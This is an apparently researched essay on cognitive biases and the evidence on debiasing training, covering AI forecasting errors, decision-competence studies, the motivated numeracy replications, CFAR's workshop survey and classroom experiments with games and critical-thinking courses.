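The best-known public predictions have mostly failed in the other direction, by expecting too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of them and counted five as settled by September 2026. Four of the five were wrong. They predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters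 had thought almost impossible by then.

One success in five is not a fair measure of how well AI executives forecast, because whoever runs the unsigned site both selects what it calls the loudest predictions and grades them. An executive may also promise more than they believe, for example to attract investors, in which case the cause would be incentives rather than bias. The executives do appear more optimistic than other specialists, since Portfolio reports that the median expert on FRI's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

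### Hard questions and biased answers

Some of these errors come from the difficulty of the subject, as the disagreement among informed people shows. In 2016, 12% of researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was at least 81% likely to be broadly correct, while 26% gave it a 20% chance or less. Forecasts have also shifted in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 and again in 2019 moved their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. Some of that change was surely a sensible response to news, since chatbots had improved enormously in the meantime.

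Researchers disagree even about what AI can already do, a question that requires no forecasting. In an online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already exists, although the pollsters had defined the term. More than half said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, but these answers are far apart for people who can all try the same systems.

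A smaller and better-informed group was just as divided. Before the tests described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that an AI agent would write a paper good enough for expert reviewers to accept. They knew exactly how the agent worked, but not which research questions it would get. Two said 10% or less, five said 20% to 30%, four said 40% to 60%, and one said 95%. The agents did all the engineering in both test cases, but the reviewers rejected both papers. Seven coauthors had guessed that a failure would come from weak creativity and judgement, and only one had expected poor execution to be the cause. The group was right to lean towards failure, but two papers are far too few to show that the person who said 95% was badly calibrated.

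The superforecasters' misses may be partly due to a habit of expecting next year to resemble this one. This usually works well because most subjects change slowly, but for language models after 2022 it produces forecasts that are too low year after year. The first miss alone could be bad luck, but a forecaster who keeps the habit after several misses is biased.

Developers in METR's early 2025 trial thought AI was helping them more than it was, while forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how much it would improve. Correcting for one group's error by expecting less or more from AI in general would have made the other group's estimates worse. Part of the conflict comes from the difference between tests and work. The forecasters underestimated AI's scores on exams and competitions, while the developers overestimated its help with a messy job in a large body of existing code. A model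 can excel at exams and still slow down that kind of work.

A correction for one kind of judgement can also go out of date. One based on the 2025 trial would have raised developers' estimates of their time with AI by about half, from 80 minutes to 119. If the returning developers still estimated 80 minutes that autumn, the corrected figure would have been far too high, because METR estimated their actual time at 82 minutes and suspected the true figure was lower.

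## Whether people who reason better also decide better

If biased reasoning causes serious mistakes, people who reason well should make fewer of them. Researchers can rarely test this on the people who run reactors or AI companies, but they have compared ordinary adults' scores on reasoning tests with what has gone wrong in their lives.

### Reasoning tests and bad outcomes

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, evaluated a set of tasks known as the Adult Decision-Making Competence test, or A-DMC. In the version with six tasks, people:

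- make the same choice twice, once framed as a gain and once as a loss
- decide whether to abandon something they have already paid for
- answer factual questions and say how sure they are of each answer
- estimate risks, which must fit together (an accident can't be likelier in the next year than in the next five years)
- follow a stated rule to pick the best product from a table of ratings
- guess how many of their peers think that various kinds of bad behaviour are sometimes acceptable

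In a second questionnaire, the Decision Outcomes Inventory, people report which of 41 bad outcomes they experienced in the past ten years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. They also report whether each outcome was possible for them, since only someone who has flown can have missed a flight. Their score depends on the share of possible bad outcomes they experienced.

People with higher scores on the A-DMC had better outcomes. UBC Sauder's *Adult*, an online guide to the test, gives the original correlation as 0.29, so differences in scores account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Scott Alexander guessed a much weaker correlation, 0.1, for advanced rationality techniques, but the A-DMC measures ordinary good reasoning, which he already thought was useful.

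*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015) reanalyzes the data from 360 people in Pittsburgh aged 18 to 88, looking at each outcome separately. People with test scores in the lower half had experienced 32% of the bad outcomes they could have had, compared with 25% for people in the upper half. The table shows six of the outcomes. An odds ratio of 0.25 means that someone who scores one standard deviation higher has a quarter of the odds of that outcome.

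| Outcome | Lower half | Upper half | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjusting for age and social status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicked out of a rented home | 23.6% | 3.4% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| More than five speeding tickets | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Quit a job after a week | 23.2% | 2.6% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Paid rent or mortgage two weeks late | 31.6% | 19.4% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
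| Over $5,000 in credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% | 1.43 | 1.49 |

Age and socioeconomic status explain nearly all of the link between reasoning scores and bankruptcy or late rent, but little of the link with eviction or speeding. People with higher scores have more credit card debt, perhaps because banks lend more to them. Across all the outcomes, adjusting for age and socioeconomic status shrinks the link from 0.26 to 0.15 standard deviations.

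The true figure could be lower still, because Parker and colleagues had only a rough measure of socioeconomic status, based on which local organisation had recruited each person. It could also be higher, because bad decisions can make people poor, and adjusting for poverty then hides part of the harm they did. The outcomes are also self-reported, and some may not reflect a bad decision. A divorce, for example, may be the best way out of a bad marriage.

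Intelligence is the most obvious rival explanation, since it helps people do well both on tests and in life. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that the link with outcomes remained statistically significant after they controlled for cognitive ability. The test therefore seems to measure something that intelligence tests miss, though not necessarily freedom from bias. People who pay their electricity bills on time, for example, may just be well organised. *Decision-making competence*, a 2020 review, suggests that motivation, emotional control and experience may all contribute to the scores.

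Reasoning ability also seems fairly stable. Parker and Fischhoff (2005) gave an earlier version of the test to young people, and *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) followed that group for 11 years. Early scores predicted later ones even after adjustment for cognitive ability, and people with higher scores reported less delinquency and cannabis use. But much of that behaviour dated from adolescence, before or around the time of the first test, so the study does not show that better reasoning reduced it.

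Parker and Fischhoff also found that scores on the separate tasks were only weakly related. A manager who readily abandons a failing project may still be overconfident about the next one, so a course that fixes one bias may not fix the others.

The evidence is weaker for people who resemble those in charge of powerful technology. *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress* describes an earlier study of two professional groups, in which A-DMC scores did not help to explain well-being, daily hassles or bad decision outcomes. It also reports that senior American leaders score higher on the test than the Pittsburgh sample. Differences among people who all reason fairly well may be too small to matter, or the inventory may cover the wrong outcomes. It includes eviction, which few senior engineers experience, but has no question about misjudging a safety test.

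### Intelligence and one's own side

Intelligence helps people avoid some biases, but it gives little protection against myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side. In a study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008), American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. When the car was German, 78% thought the United States should ban it, but when it was American, only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on a university entrance test favoured their own country as much as the others did.

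Intelligent people are no better at noticing their own biases. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more than in oneself. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several well-known biases to students and asked how prone they and other students were to them. Most thought they were less biased than their peers, and the gap was, if anything, slightly larger among students with higher cognitive ability. Any one of these students could have been right. When the researchers gave the students problems that reveal these biases, those without a blind spot did no better at avoiding them.

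This makes self-assessment a poor way to decide who needs a second opinion. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that people with a large blind spot paid less attention to advice, so the managers who most need an outside review may be the least likely to ask for one or listen to it.

### Numeracy and political data

A more alarming claim is that reasoning ability makes people more partisan. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a table of invented results. For some people, the table showed whether a skin cream made rashes better or worse. For others, the same numbers showed whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives one version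 of the handgun table:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of the cities without one (107 of 128), so cities with a ban did better. The ban looks harmful to someone who compares only the 223 cities with the 107 and ignores how many cities were in each group. The managers who compared only the damaged shuttle flights before the Challenger launch also left out numbers they needed.

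Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. More numerate people did much better on the skin cream version, but on the handgun version their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people who got three of the nine numeracy questions right were 25 percentage points more likely to read the handgun table correctly when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't. For people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points.

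Kahan and colleagues explain this as selective effort. Numerate people accept a first impression they like, but when they dislike it, they check the percentages and find the mistake. If so, training people in statistics could deepen a dispute about a dangerous technology, because each side would become better at finding the errors that hurt its case. But the 20-point difference between the two gaps was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 36.

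Most later studies have not found that the most numerate people are more polarised. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The count depends on what qualifies as a replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, for example, reported a version of the effect among 746 Western Europeans but did not find greater polarisation among the most numerate, and Stagnaro's team counts their study as a failure.

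Kahan objected to early reports that his study had failed to replicate. In an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told one team that their study differed from his in size, in design and in how much its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. To address this kind of objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice the size of the original sample, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They also added four topics, including immigration and taxes.

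People were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not it did. On handguns, the original topic, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. The original pattern was a larger gap among the more numerate, though the difference between the halves here could be due to chance.

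In three newer studies with 2,799 participants, McKenna and Dunning's *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (2024) also found a political bias unrelated to numeracy. Participants were asked to explain their answers. When the data favoured their side, they chose the correct answer more often but did not give more valid reasons for it. They seem to have picked the conclusion they liked and then found a convenient justification. This result counts against Kahan's explanation, which requires numerate people to do the arithmetic when it helps their side. Statistical training did not reduce the bias.

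People also have an innocent reason to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one, since it is more likely to contain a mistake. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 critique, argues that the mechanism Kahan describes would not count as motivated reasoning even by his own definition. Still, the partisan gap in the 2023 study fell only from 9 points to 8 when the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy, so those beliefs explain little of it.

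This research suggests that numeracy makes people more accurate but not less partisan. A company that hires more numerate safety reviewers should get better reviews, but if all the reviewers want the product to succeed, their reviews will probably still be biased in its favor. These studies give less support than the original experiment did to Yudkowsky's fear that learning about bias makes people more partisan, although they tested skill with numbers, not knowledge of biases.

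### Whether the biases are really mistakes

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many supposed biases are sensible shortcuts that psychologists have tested in artificial settings or judged by too narrow a standard. In one experiment, he and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. Sixty-two percent of the American students correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the German students. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and guessed that the city they recognised was bigger. Knowing less helped them because large cities tend to be better known.

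Gigerenzer's criticism also applies to framing. A surgeon who says nine in ten patients survive an operation is probably recommending it, while one who says one in ten die may be warning against it. A patient who reacts to the wording is inconsistent by the standards of a reasoning test, but may be using real information about what the surgeon advises.

*Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence* describes two standards that such tests use: whether a person's answers are consistent with each other and whether they are correct. Gigerenzer's objection is strongest against consistency, because people can be inconsistent without much harm. Errors of correctness are harder to defend, as when an engineer says she is 99% sure and is wrong one time in five.

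In Pittsburgh, people who made more errors on the A-DMC did worse in life, even after adjustment for age and social status. This counts against the broad objection that the errors are mostly sensible in daily life, because people who made them should then have done about as well as everyone else. A narrower objection could still be right, because the total score combines all six tasks. The link with outcomes could come mainly from overconfidence and failing to follow rules, while reacting to how a choice is worded does no harm. The lack of a link among professionals also fits Gigerenzer's view, since experienced people may have learned which shortcuts work in their jobs.

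Gigerenzer does not claim that shortcuts work everywhere. Guessing that the more familiar of two cities is larger works because larger cities tend to be better known, but it would fail if people had heard of a town only because of a murder there. Trusting something because it has worked so far is reasonable for a kettle, but NASA's managers were wrong to apply that rule to the space shuttle's damaged O-rings.

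### How CFAR's participants changed

CFAR, which ran the rationality workshops, studied its own participants. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by CFAR researcher Keys, compares participants' surveys from shortly before a four-day workshop with surveys from about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. Their average age was 27.

Thirteen of the 24 measures showed statistically significant improvements, compared with about one expected by chance. People reported planning their projects better (d = 0.45), finding their emotions more helpful (0.41), and being more satisfied with their work (0.36). They also said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Their income and working hours did not change significantly.

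These results provide little evidence about whether the participants reasoned better, because CFAR chose not to focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs. The survey included questions on four kinds of reasoning error, but half of the participants answered each question before the workshop and half after it, so the groups being compared were small. In the calibration, anchoring and framing tests, the two groups combined showed no significant bias, so there was no measurable bias for the workshop to reduce. The anchoring result is surprising because the effect appeared in all 36 samples of the 2014 replication project. CFAR's participants may have been unusually resistant to anchoring, or the question may have been a poor test.

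The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to know. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

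Most of the other measures were self-reported. Keys points out that the workshop teaches people to plan for obstacles and use their emotions, so participants may have learned which answers sound good. He therefore gives less weight to the results for those two skills, which were the largest in the study. People who got little from the workshop may also have ignored the second survey. If everyone who didn't reply had stayed the same, the largest effect would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. But Keys followed up with nonrespondents from two workshops until 88% had replied, and their average improvement was the same as in the full sample.

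The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but for this study it did not want to keep people who wished to attend away for a year. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much the participants would have improved anyway. Keys argues that steady personal growth can't explain the results, because people who answered the second survey after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six.

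This argument does not rule out a quick recovery from a bad patch. Someone who signs up for a workshop because their life feels stuck may well, without any help, feel less stuck six months later and stay that way. Keys asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether people tended to arrive at a high or low point in their lives. On average, the staff's answers leaned slightly towards a high point, which would make the improvement harder to explain as a recovery. But these answers were only impressions, and the study did not measure how people felt in the months before they signed up.

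### The rationalist community's record

The wider rationalist community has practised and discussed better reasoning for much longer than the four days of a workshop. Its best-known success is taking the dangers of AI seriously years before most researchers or governments did. Some members also urged people to prepare for covid in February 2020, when many officials were still playing down the risk.

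The rationality community's early attention to AI is weak evidence that its reasoning techniques work, because Yudkowsky was worried about AI before he wrote his essays on rationality, and the essays attracted readers who were open to that worry. It is also unclear whether this attention made anyone safer, and it may have sped up the technology the community feared. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met one of their first major investors, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute.

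In 2025, journalists examined several harmful groups that had grown out of the rationalist community. The most notorious was the Zizians, a small group whose members had protested against CFAR in 2019. News reports linked the group to six deaths, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, investigated several groups in "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" (2025). Brennan argued that Yudkowsky's essays seem to promise that people who learn to think better can join a small elite who will shape humanity's future. When the essays don't transform their lives, readers may follow a leader who claims to offer what is missing.

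Believing that the fate of the world is at stake can make extreme acts seem reasonable. Someone who reasons step by step from that belief, without friends or colleagues outside their group to object, can reach a terrible conclusion while feeling unusually rational. The bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias more easily in others than in oneself, would make that feeling hard to correct alone.

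These cases show that years of studying bias do not reliably prevent disastrous judgement, but they can't show whether studying it made such judgement more or less likely. The violent groups contained a tiny fraction of the people who have read LessWrong, and nobody knows how many people who were just as young, isolated and drawn to radical ideas joined harmful groups without ever reading about rationality. The community's successes are also hard to interpret. People who were already curious and careful about evidence were more likely to join, so even a perfect count of the community's good and bad decisions would not separate the effect of its teaching from the traits its members already had.

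## Laboratory and classroom experiments on debiasing training

Researchers measure the effect of debiasing training by testing people for bias before and after it, ideally comparing them with similar people who had no training. They have mostly done this in laboratories and university classrooms, with students or paid volunteers.

### Four ways to correct a bias

In 1982 Baruch Fischhoff described four strategies for debiasing people, which Morewedge and colleagues later built into their own training. Applied to overconfidence, they look like this:

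- Warn people about the bias. A teacher explains that most people are too sure of their answers.
- Teach its direction. Students learn that their ranges tend to be too narrow, so they should widen them.
- Give personal feedback. A student finds out that her own 90% ranges contained the right answer only six times in ten.
- Offer extended practice with coaching. She answers new questions, gets more feedback, and learns to list reasons why she might be wrong before she sets a range.

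Warning people about a bias takes little effort, but the bias blind spot makes it easy for them to assume that the warning is about others. People who know the direction of a bias know which way to adjust, but they can learn how far to adjust only from feedback on their own answers.

Many courses do little more than warn students about biases. According to Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), critical-thinking textbooks that cover biases usually name them, sort them into types and define them.

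### Knowing a rule and noticing when to use it

Most students already accept the rules that critical thinking courses teach. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, describe asking a class about someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Nearly everyone sees that the timing doesn't prove the chocolate caused the acne. Yet the same students may judge whether the death penalty deters murder by their politics, and whether an exercise plan works by how a friend got on with it. Both questions require a comparison with similar places that don't have the death penalty or similar people who didn't follow the plan, but students can't tell this from the wording, as they can from a chapter title in class.

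Professional training doesn't prevent inconsistent judgments. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent as other academics when they judge similar moral dilemmas, according to studies that Morewedge and colleagues cite. Physicians change their minds as readily as patients when they hear a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate, although they surely know that 10% dying means 90% surviving.

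Practising spotting the same problem in different settings may help reduce biases. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015), 100 Hungarian students had three hours of training and 54 had none. The trained students learned about some biases from definitions and advice, and about others by looking for analogies between situations. Four weeks later, only the analogy training had a measurable benefit, which appeared in a combined score for four statistical biases but not clearly in any single bias.

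### Statistics students and baseball

A baseball player who has a brilliant first season usually does worse in his second. Regression to the mean is a more likely explanation than the jinx fans talk about, because a brilliant season takes luck as well as skill, and the luck seldom repeats.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) used this puzzle to test whether an introductory statistics course changed how students thought outside class. They telephoned some students near the start of the course and others near the end, for what seemed to be a survey about sport. Those near the end were more likely to mention chance or small samples. Bishop and colleagues put the effect on how often students reasoned this way at d = 0.48 for the second-season slump and 0.42 for a similar question about early batting averages. The effects on the quality of the reasoning were 0.26 and 0.40, respectively. These are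 small to medium effects, but the students had no reason to connect the call with their course.

In 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, using examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, people did as well on the subject they had not studied as on the one they had. Two weeks later they did worse on the unfamiliar subject, though still better than people with no training. So transfer seems to fade faster than the skill, and a test given on the day of the course will probably overstate how well the training transfers.

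### Computer games and videos

Morewedge and colleagues tried much shorter training in two experiments funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They measured the biases of volunteers in Pittsburgh, then randomly assigned each one to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a video for half an hour. The 481 people who finished the laboratory sessions took a second test straight after the training. About four fifths of them took a third test online, eight weeks later in one experiment and twelve weeks later in the other.

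In one of the games, players search for a missing neighbour, testing hunches and judging other characters on little evidence. After each level, they see how biased their choices were, learn how to avoid those biases and answer practice questions. The game therefore uses all four of Fischhoff's strategies. The video explains the biases and suggests ways to avoid them, but can't give viewers feedback.

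The table shows how far each bias fell from its level before training, in Cohen's d. The fundamental attribution error is explaining someone's behaviour by their character when circumstances are the cause. Projection is assuming that other people think and feel as one does. Representativeness is judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case.

| Bias | Game, same day | Game, 8 or 12 weeks | Video, same day | Video, 8 or 12 weeks |
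|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These effects are large for an hour of training, and much of the improvement lasted. Averaged over the three biases in each experiment, the games cut bias scores by 46% and 32% on the day of training, and scores were still 35% and 24% lower at the last test. But the improvement in confirmation bias, perhaps the most worrying of the six biases for anyone reviewing a dangerous project, had nearly halved after eight weeks.

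In the experiment with the missing neighbour, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a quiz about recognising biases, compared with 59 for those who played the game, but the game did more to reduce all three biases. This is good evidence that learning to recognise biases is a poor substitute for practice in avoiding them.

It is harder to say which part of the game made the difference, because the game took twice as long as the video and also taught some logic and statistics. Half of the players completed only the first round, and their overall bias fell by about as much as the other players'. This is a reason to doubt that more practice adds much after the first round of feedback.

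The experiment also included a small test of transfer, measuring confirmation bias with six kinds of question, only three of which the game had taught. On the day of the training, people improved about equally on both sets (d = 0.78 and 0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the kinds they had practised and 0.65 on those they hadn't. People may have learned something general, but it would be odd for a lesson to last longer on questions it never covered, and some of the improvement could have come from having taken similar tests before.

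Neither experiment can rule out that practice at the tests explains some of the improvement, because everyone had some kind of training. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes another experiment in which one group watched a video unrelated to bias. Those people were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who had played debiasing games. The figures in the table therefore probably include some benefit from practice. Practice doesn't explain the advantage of the games over the videos, since both groups took the same tests.

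Korteling and colleagues also dismiss the results on anchoring as meaningless, because people's answers to the different anchoring questions were only loosely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this relationship, was between 0.52 and 0.62, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. "Meaningless" seems too strong, because a noisy test tends to be more likely to hide an improvement than to create a false one. But when the answers are so loosely related, doing better on the questions may not mean that someone is less prone to anchoring in general.

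### A term of critical thinking

Bishop and colleagues report the largest effects, from a course that lasted a whole term. They compared 113 students in two critical-thinking classes at an American university with 284 students in three other introductory philosophy classes. The critical-thinking course taught five rules:

- don't infer a cause from a correlation alone
- expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones
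- ignore costs that nobody can recover
- compare an option with the best alternative
- don't expect independent events, such as coin flips, to even out (the gambler's fallacy)

The teaching had two stages. In the first, students worked out each rule for themselves from an easy case, such as the one about chocolate and acne, and committed to it in front of the class. They also learned a short rhyme for each rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses." The second stage lasted for the rest of the term and took up most of the course. The teacher set harder problems on subjects such as capital punishment and mixed the rules together, so that students had to recognize which one applied, the part that people find difficult. When students broke a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

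Both groups took the same test at the start and end of term, with one question for each rule. In the sunk-cost question, Sam has paid a non-refundable $500 deposit on a beach house but now realises he would enjoy a mountain resort far more. Students rated how much reason these facts gave them to think the deposit counts in favour of going to the beach, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason).

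The intended answer is 1, because Sam has lost the $500 deposit wherever he goes. Suppose the beach is worth $800 to him and the mountains $1,200, after subtracting anything he still has to pay. Subtracting the deposit from both leaves $300 and $700, so the mountains are better by $400 whether or not he counts the deposit.

The answer is less obvious if the deposit covers part of the rent. If each holiday costs $1,000, Sam has to pay only another $500 for the beach but the full $1,000 for the mountains. A careful student might count that difference in the beach's favour. A student who has learned to ignore any money already spent would still give the intended answer.

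The table shows the average ratings. Lower is better in every row.

| Rule | Trained, start of term | Trained, end | Controls, start | Controls, end | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.74 | 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Sunk costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.53 | 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Alternatives | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 | 1.35 |
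| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.66 | 0.18 |

The trained students improved greatly on four of the rules, while the controls hardly changed. Both groups did well on the gambler's fallacy from the start, which left little room to improve. An earlier comparison at the same university, with 147 trained students and 248 controls, produced the same pattern, and the gains were still there 19 weeks after the course.

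### Sixteen months later

Bishop and colleagues emailed all the students new questions on the same rules 16 months after the course. The question on sunk costs was now about whether a country's past losses were a reason to continue a war. Trained students gave an average rating of 1.86 and controls 4.17. The published effects for the four rules range from 0.83 to 1.06.

Those figures summarise the pattern across three tests, including the one at the end of term. At 16 months alone, the groups' averages differ by about 0.6 standard deviations for regression to the mean, 1.0 for causes, 1.3 for sunk costs and 1.5 for alternatives. The effects of the training therefore seem to have lasted well for three of the rules and less well for regression.

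But only 94 students replied, 28 of them trained, so even these figures are rough. For regression, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.1. The trained students who replied do not seem to have learned much more than the rest, since their end-of-term scores were close to those of the trained group as a whole (1.54 and 1.41 on sunk costs, for example). They could still have been the ones who remembered the course best.

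### Better judgement or more suspicion

In all five questions, the right answer was to reject a conclusion or accept it only weakly, so students who had become suspicious of everything would have done well. Bishop and colleagues therefore added two questions in which the evidence was reasonably good.

One of these reused the question about causes, in which crime falls by 3% after Moldova passes a new law. Without a comparison, this is weak evidence that the law worked. The new version added that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries that had not passed such a law, so students should have given a rating of 4 or more, meaning at least moderate reason to credit the law. Over the term, the trained students' average fell from 4.21 to 3.97 and the controls' rose from 4.15 to 4.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trained students' average had dropped by 1.6 points on the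 version without the comparison, so they had mostly learned to notice the missing comparison rather than to distrust every claim about a law.

However, the trained students showed some signs of excess suspicion. At 16 months, they averaged 5.57 on the other check, where the conclusion was plainly justified, compared with 6.27 for the controls. Bishop and colleagues suggest that this could be either unwarranted doubt or healthy humility. The difference would matter for a safety reviewer, because people may stop listening to someone who doubts good evidence as much as bad.

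### Why the effects may be inflated

The students chose their own courses, so the groups may have differed in ways the first test did not detect. Their similar scores at the start of term make it unlikely that the critical-thinking students were better reasoners to begin with, but they may have been keener to improve. The same teacher taught both trained classes, so the study can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of the teacher. He was also one of the researchers, and the trained students would have known what results he hoped for.

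The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan in advance. They also tested each bias with a single question. If that question happened to resemble a problem from class, the measured effect would overstate the change in students' reasoning. All the tests, including the last, had the same format, in which students read a few facts and then rated a conclusion.

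Most importantly, the test covered material that only one group had studied, so it should show very large gains, just as a French test should after a French course. The result is still useful because the students learned the rules and could apply them to new questions over a year later, which many shorter courses have not achieved. Florida State University, where Bishop works, describes the course as prompting students to avoid these biases in their everyday personal and professional lives, but the researchers did not measure anything the students did in those settings.

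### What the reviews say about lasting effects

Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that had measured a bias at least two weeks after training, or had tested people's behaviour in realistic situations unlike the training. Of 52 articles, only 12 qualified. Eleven of them tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases, and none had followed people for more than 12 weeks. The games usually reduced bias for as long as anyone measured it, and usually did better than the videos. In one experiment, however, the games' advantage over a video about the same biases had disappeared after 12 weeks.

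Only one of the 12 articles in the review tested transfer realistically, by having students who had played one of Morewedge's games later work on a business case. The review found too little evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life. It left out Fong and Nisbett's work on samples because that work measured statistical reasoning in general rather than a particular bias. With that work included, the evidence on transfer is a little better, but still limited.

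Korteling and colleagues think the lack of transfer has a deeper cause, because many biases come from the way brains process information. For example, a number someone has just heard stays in their network of associations and affects their next judgement, even if it is irrelevant. If so, training would teach people a trick for a certain type of question without changing the underlying tendency. They may be right about the tendency, but a trick can still be useful. People have no inborn ability to do long division, yet they get the right answer once they have learned the method. In practice, the trick's usefulness depends on whether people think of using it when it matters.

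A newer and much larger review, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues' *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (2025), covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. Across the 41 studies that measured how often people committed a bias, the estimated average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of that size, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students. With an effect of 2.01, like that of Bishop's course on sunk costs, the average trained student would do better than about 98%.

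Several things could explain the difference. Swaryandini's team counted only randomised trials and compared trained students with a control group, so gains from practising the tests would not be counted as effects of the training. Many of the lessons were probably also far shorter than a term. Even 0.26 may be too high, because the reviewers found some risk of publication bias and rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of flaws in how researchers ran it.

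The average combines different teaching methods, and Swaryandini and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which work best. The average also hides differences between biases. Representativeness seemed hard to overcome in the review, although training had reduced it more than any other bias in Morewedge's experiments. If one course reduces a bias and another doesn't, the choice of course and test must matter a great deal, so a single impressive result is weak evidence that the next course will work.

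### What a test score can establish

A good score on a bias test shows that someone knows a rule and can apply it when a question calls for it. In a real decision, they also have to notice that the rule applies. In a hypothetical example, a course raises the share of people who answer questions on sunk costs correctly from 30% to 80%. In a budget meeting, only one in five trained people notices that the argument is about sunk costs, and the others decide as they would have before the course. The share who decide well then rises from 30% to 40%, a gain of 10 percentage points compared with 50 on the test.

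Bishop's rules also help people see only what not to conclude. A student who rightly refuses to credit the Moldovan law with the fall in crime still doesn't know whether the law worked. The night before the Challenger launch, someone could have correctly said that the evidence on cold O-rings was incomplete, but that alone would not have settled whether to launch.

Poor scores on tests of bias are easier to interpret than good ones. If people can't apply a rule in a quiet room, when a written question nearly tells them to use it, they are unlikely to apply it in a meeting with a deadline. These tests are therefore an easy way to rule out courses that don't work.

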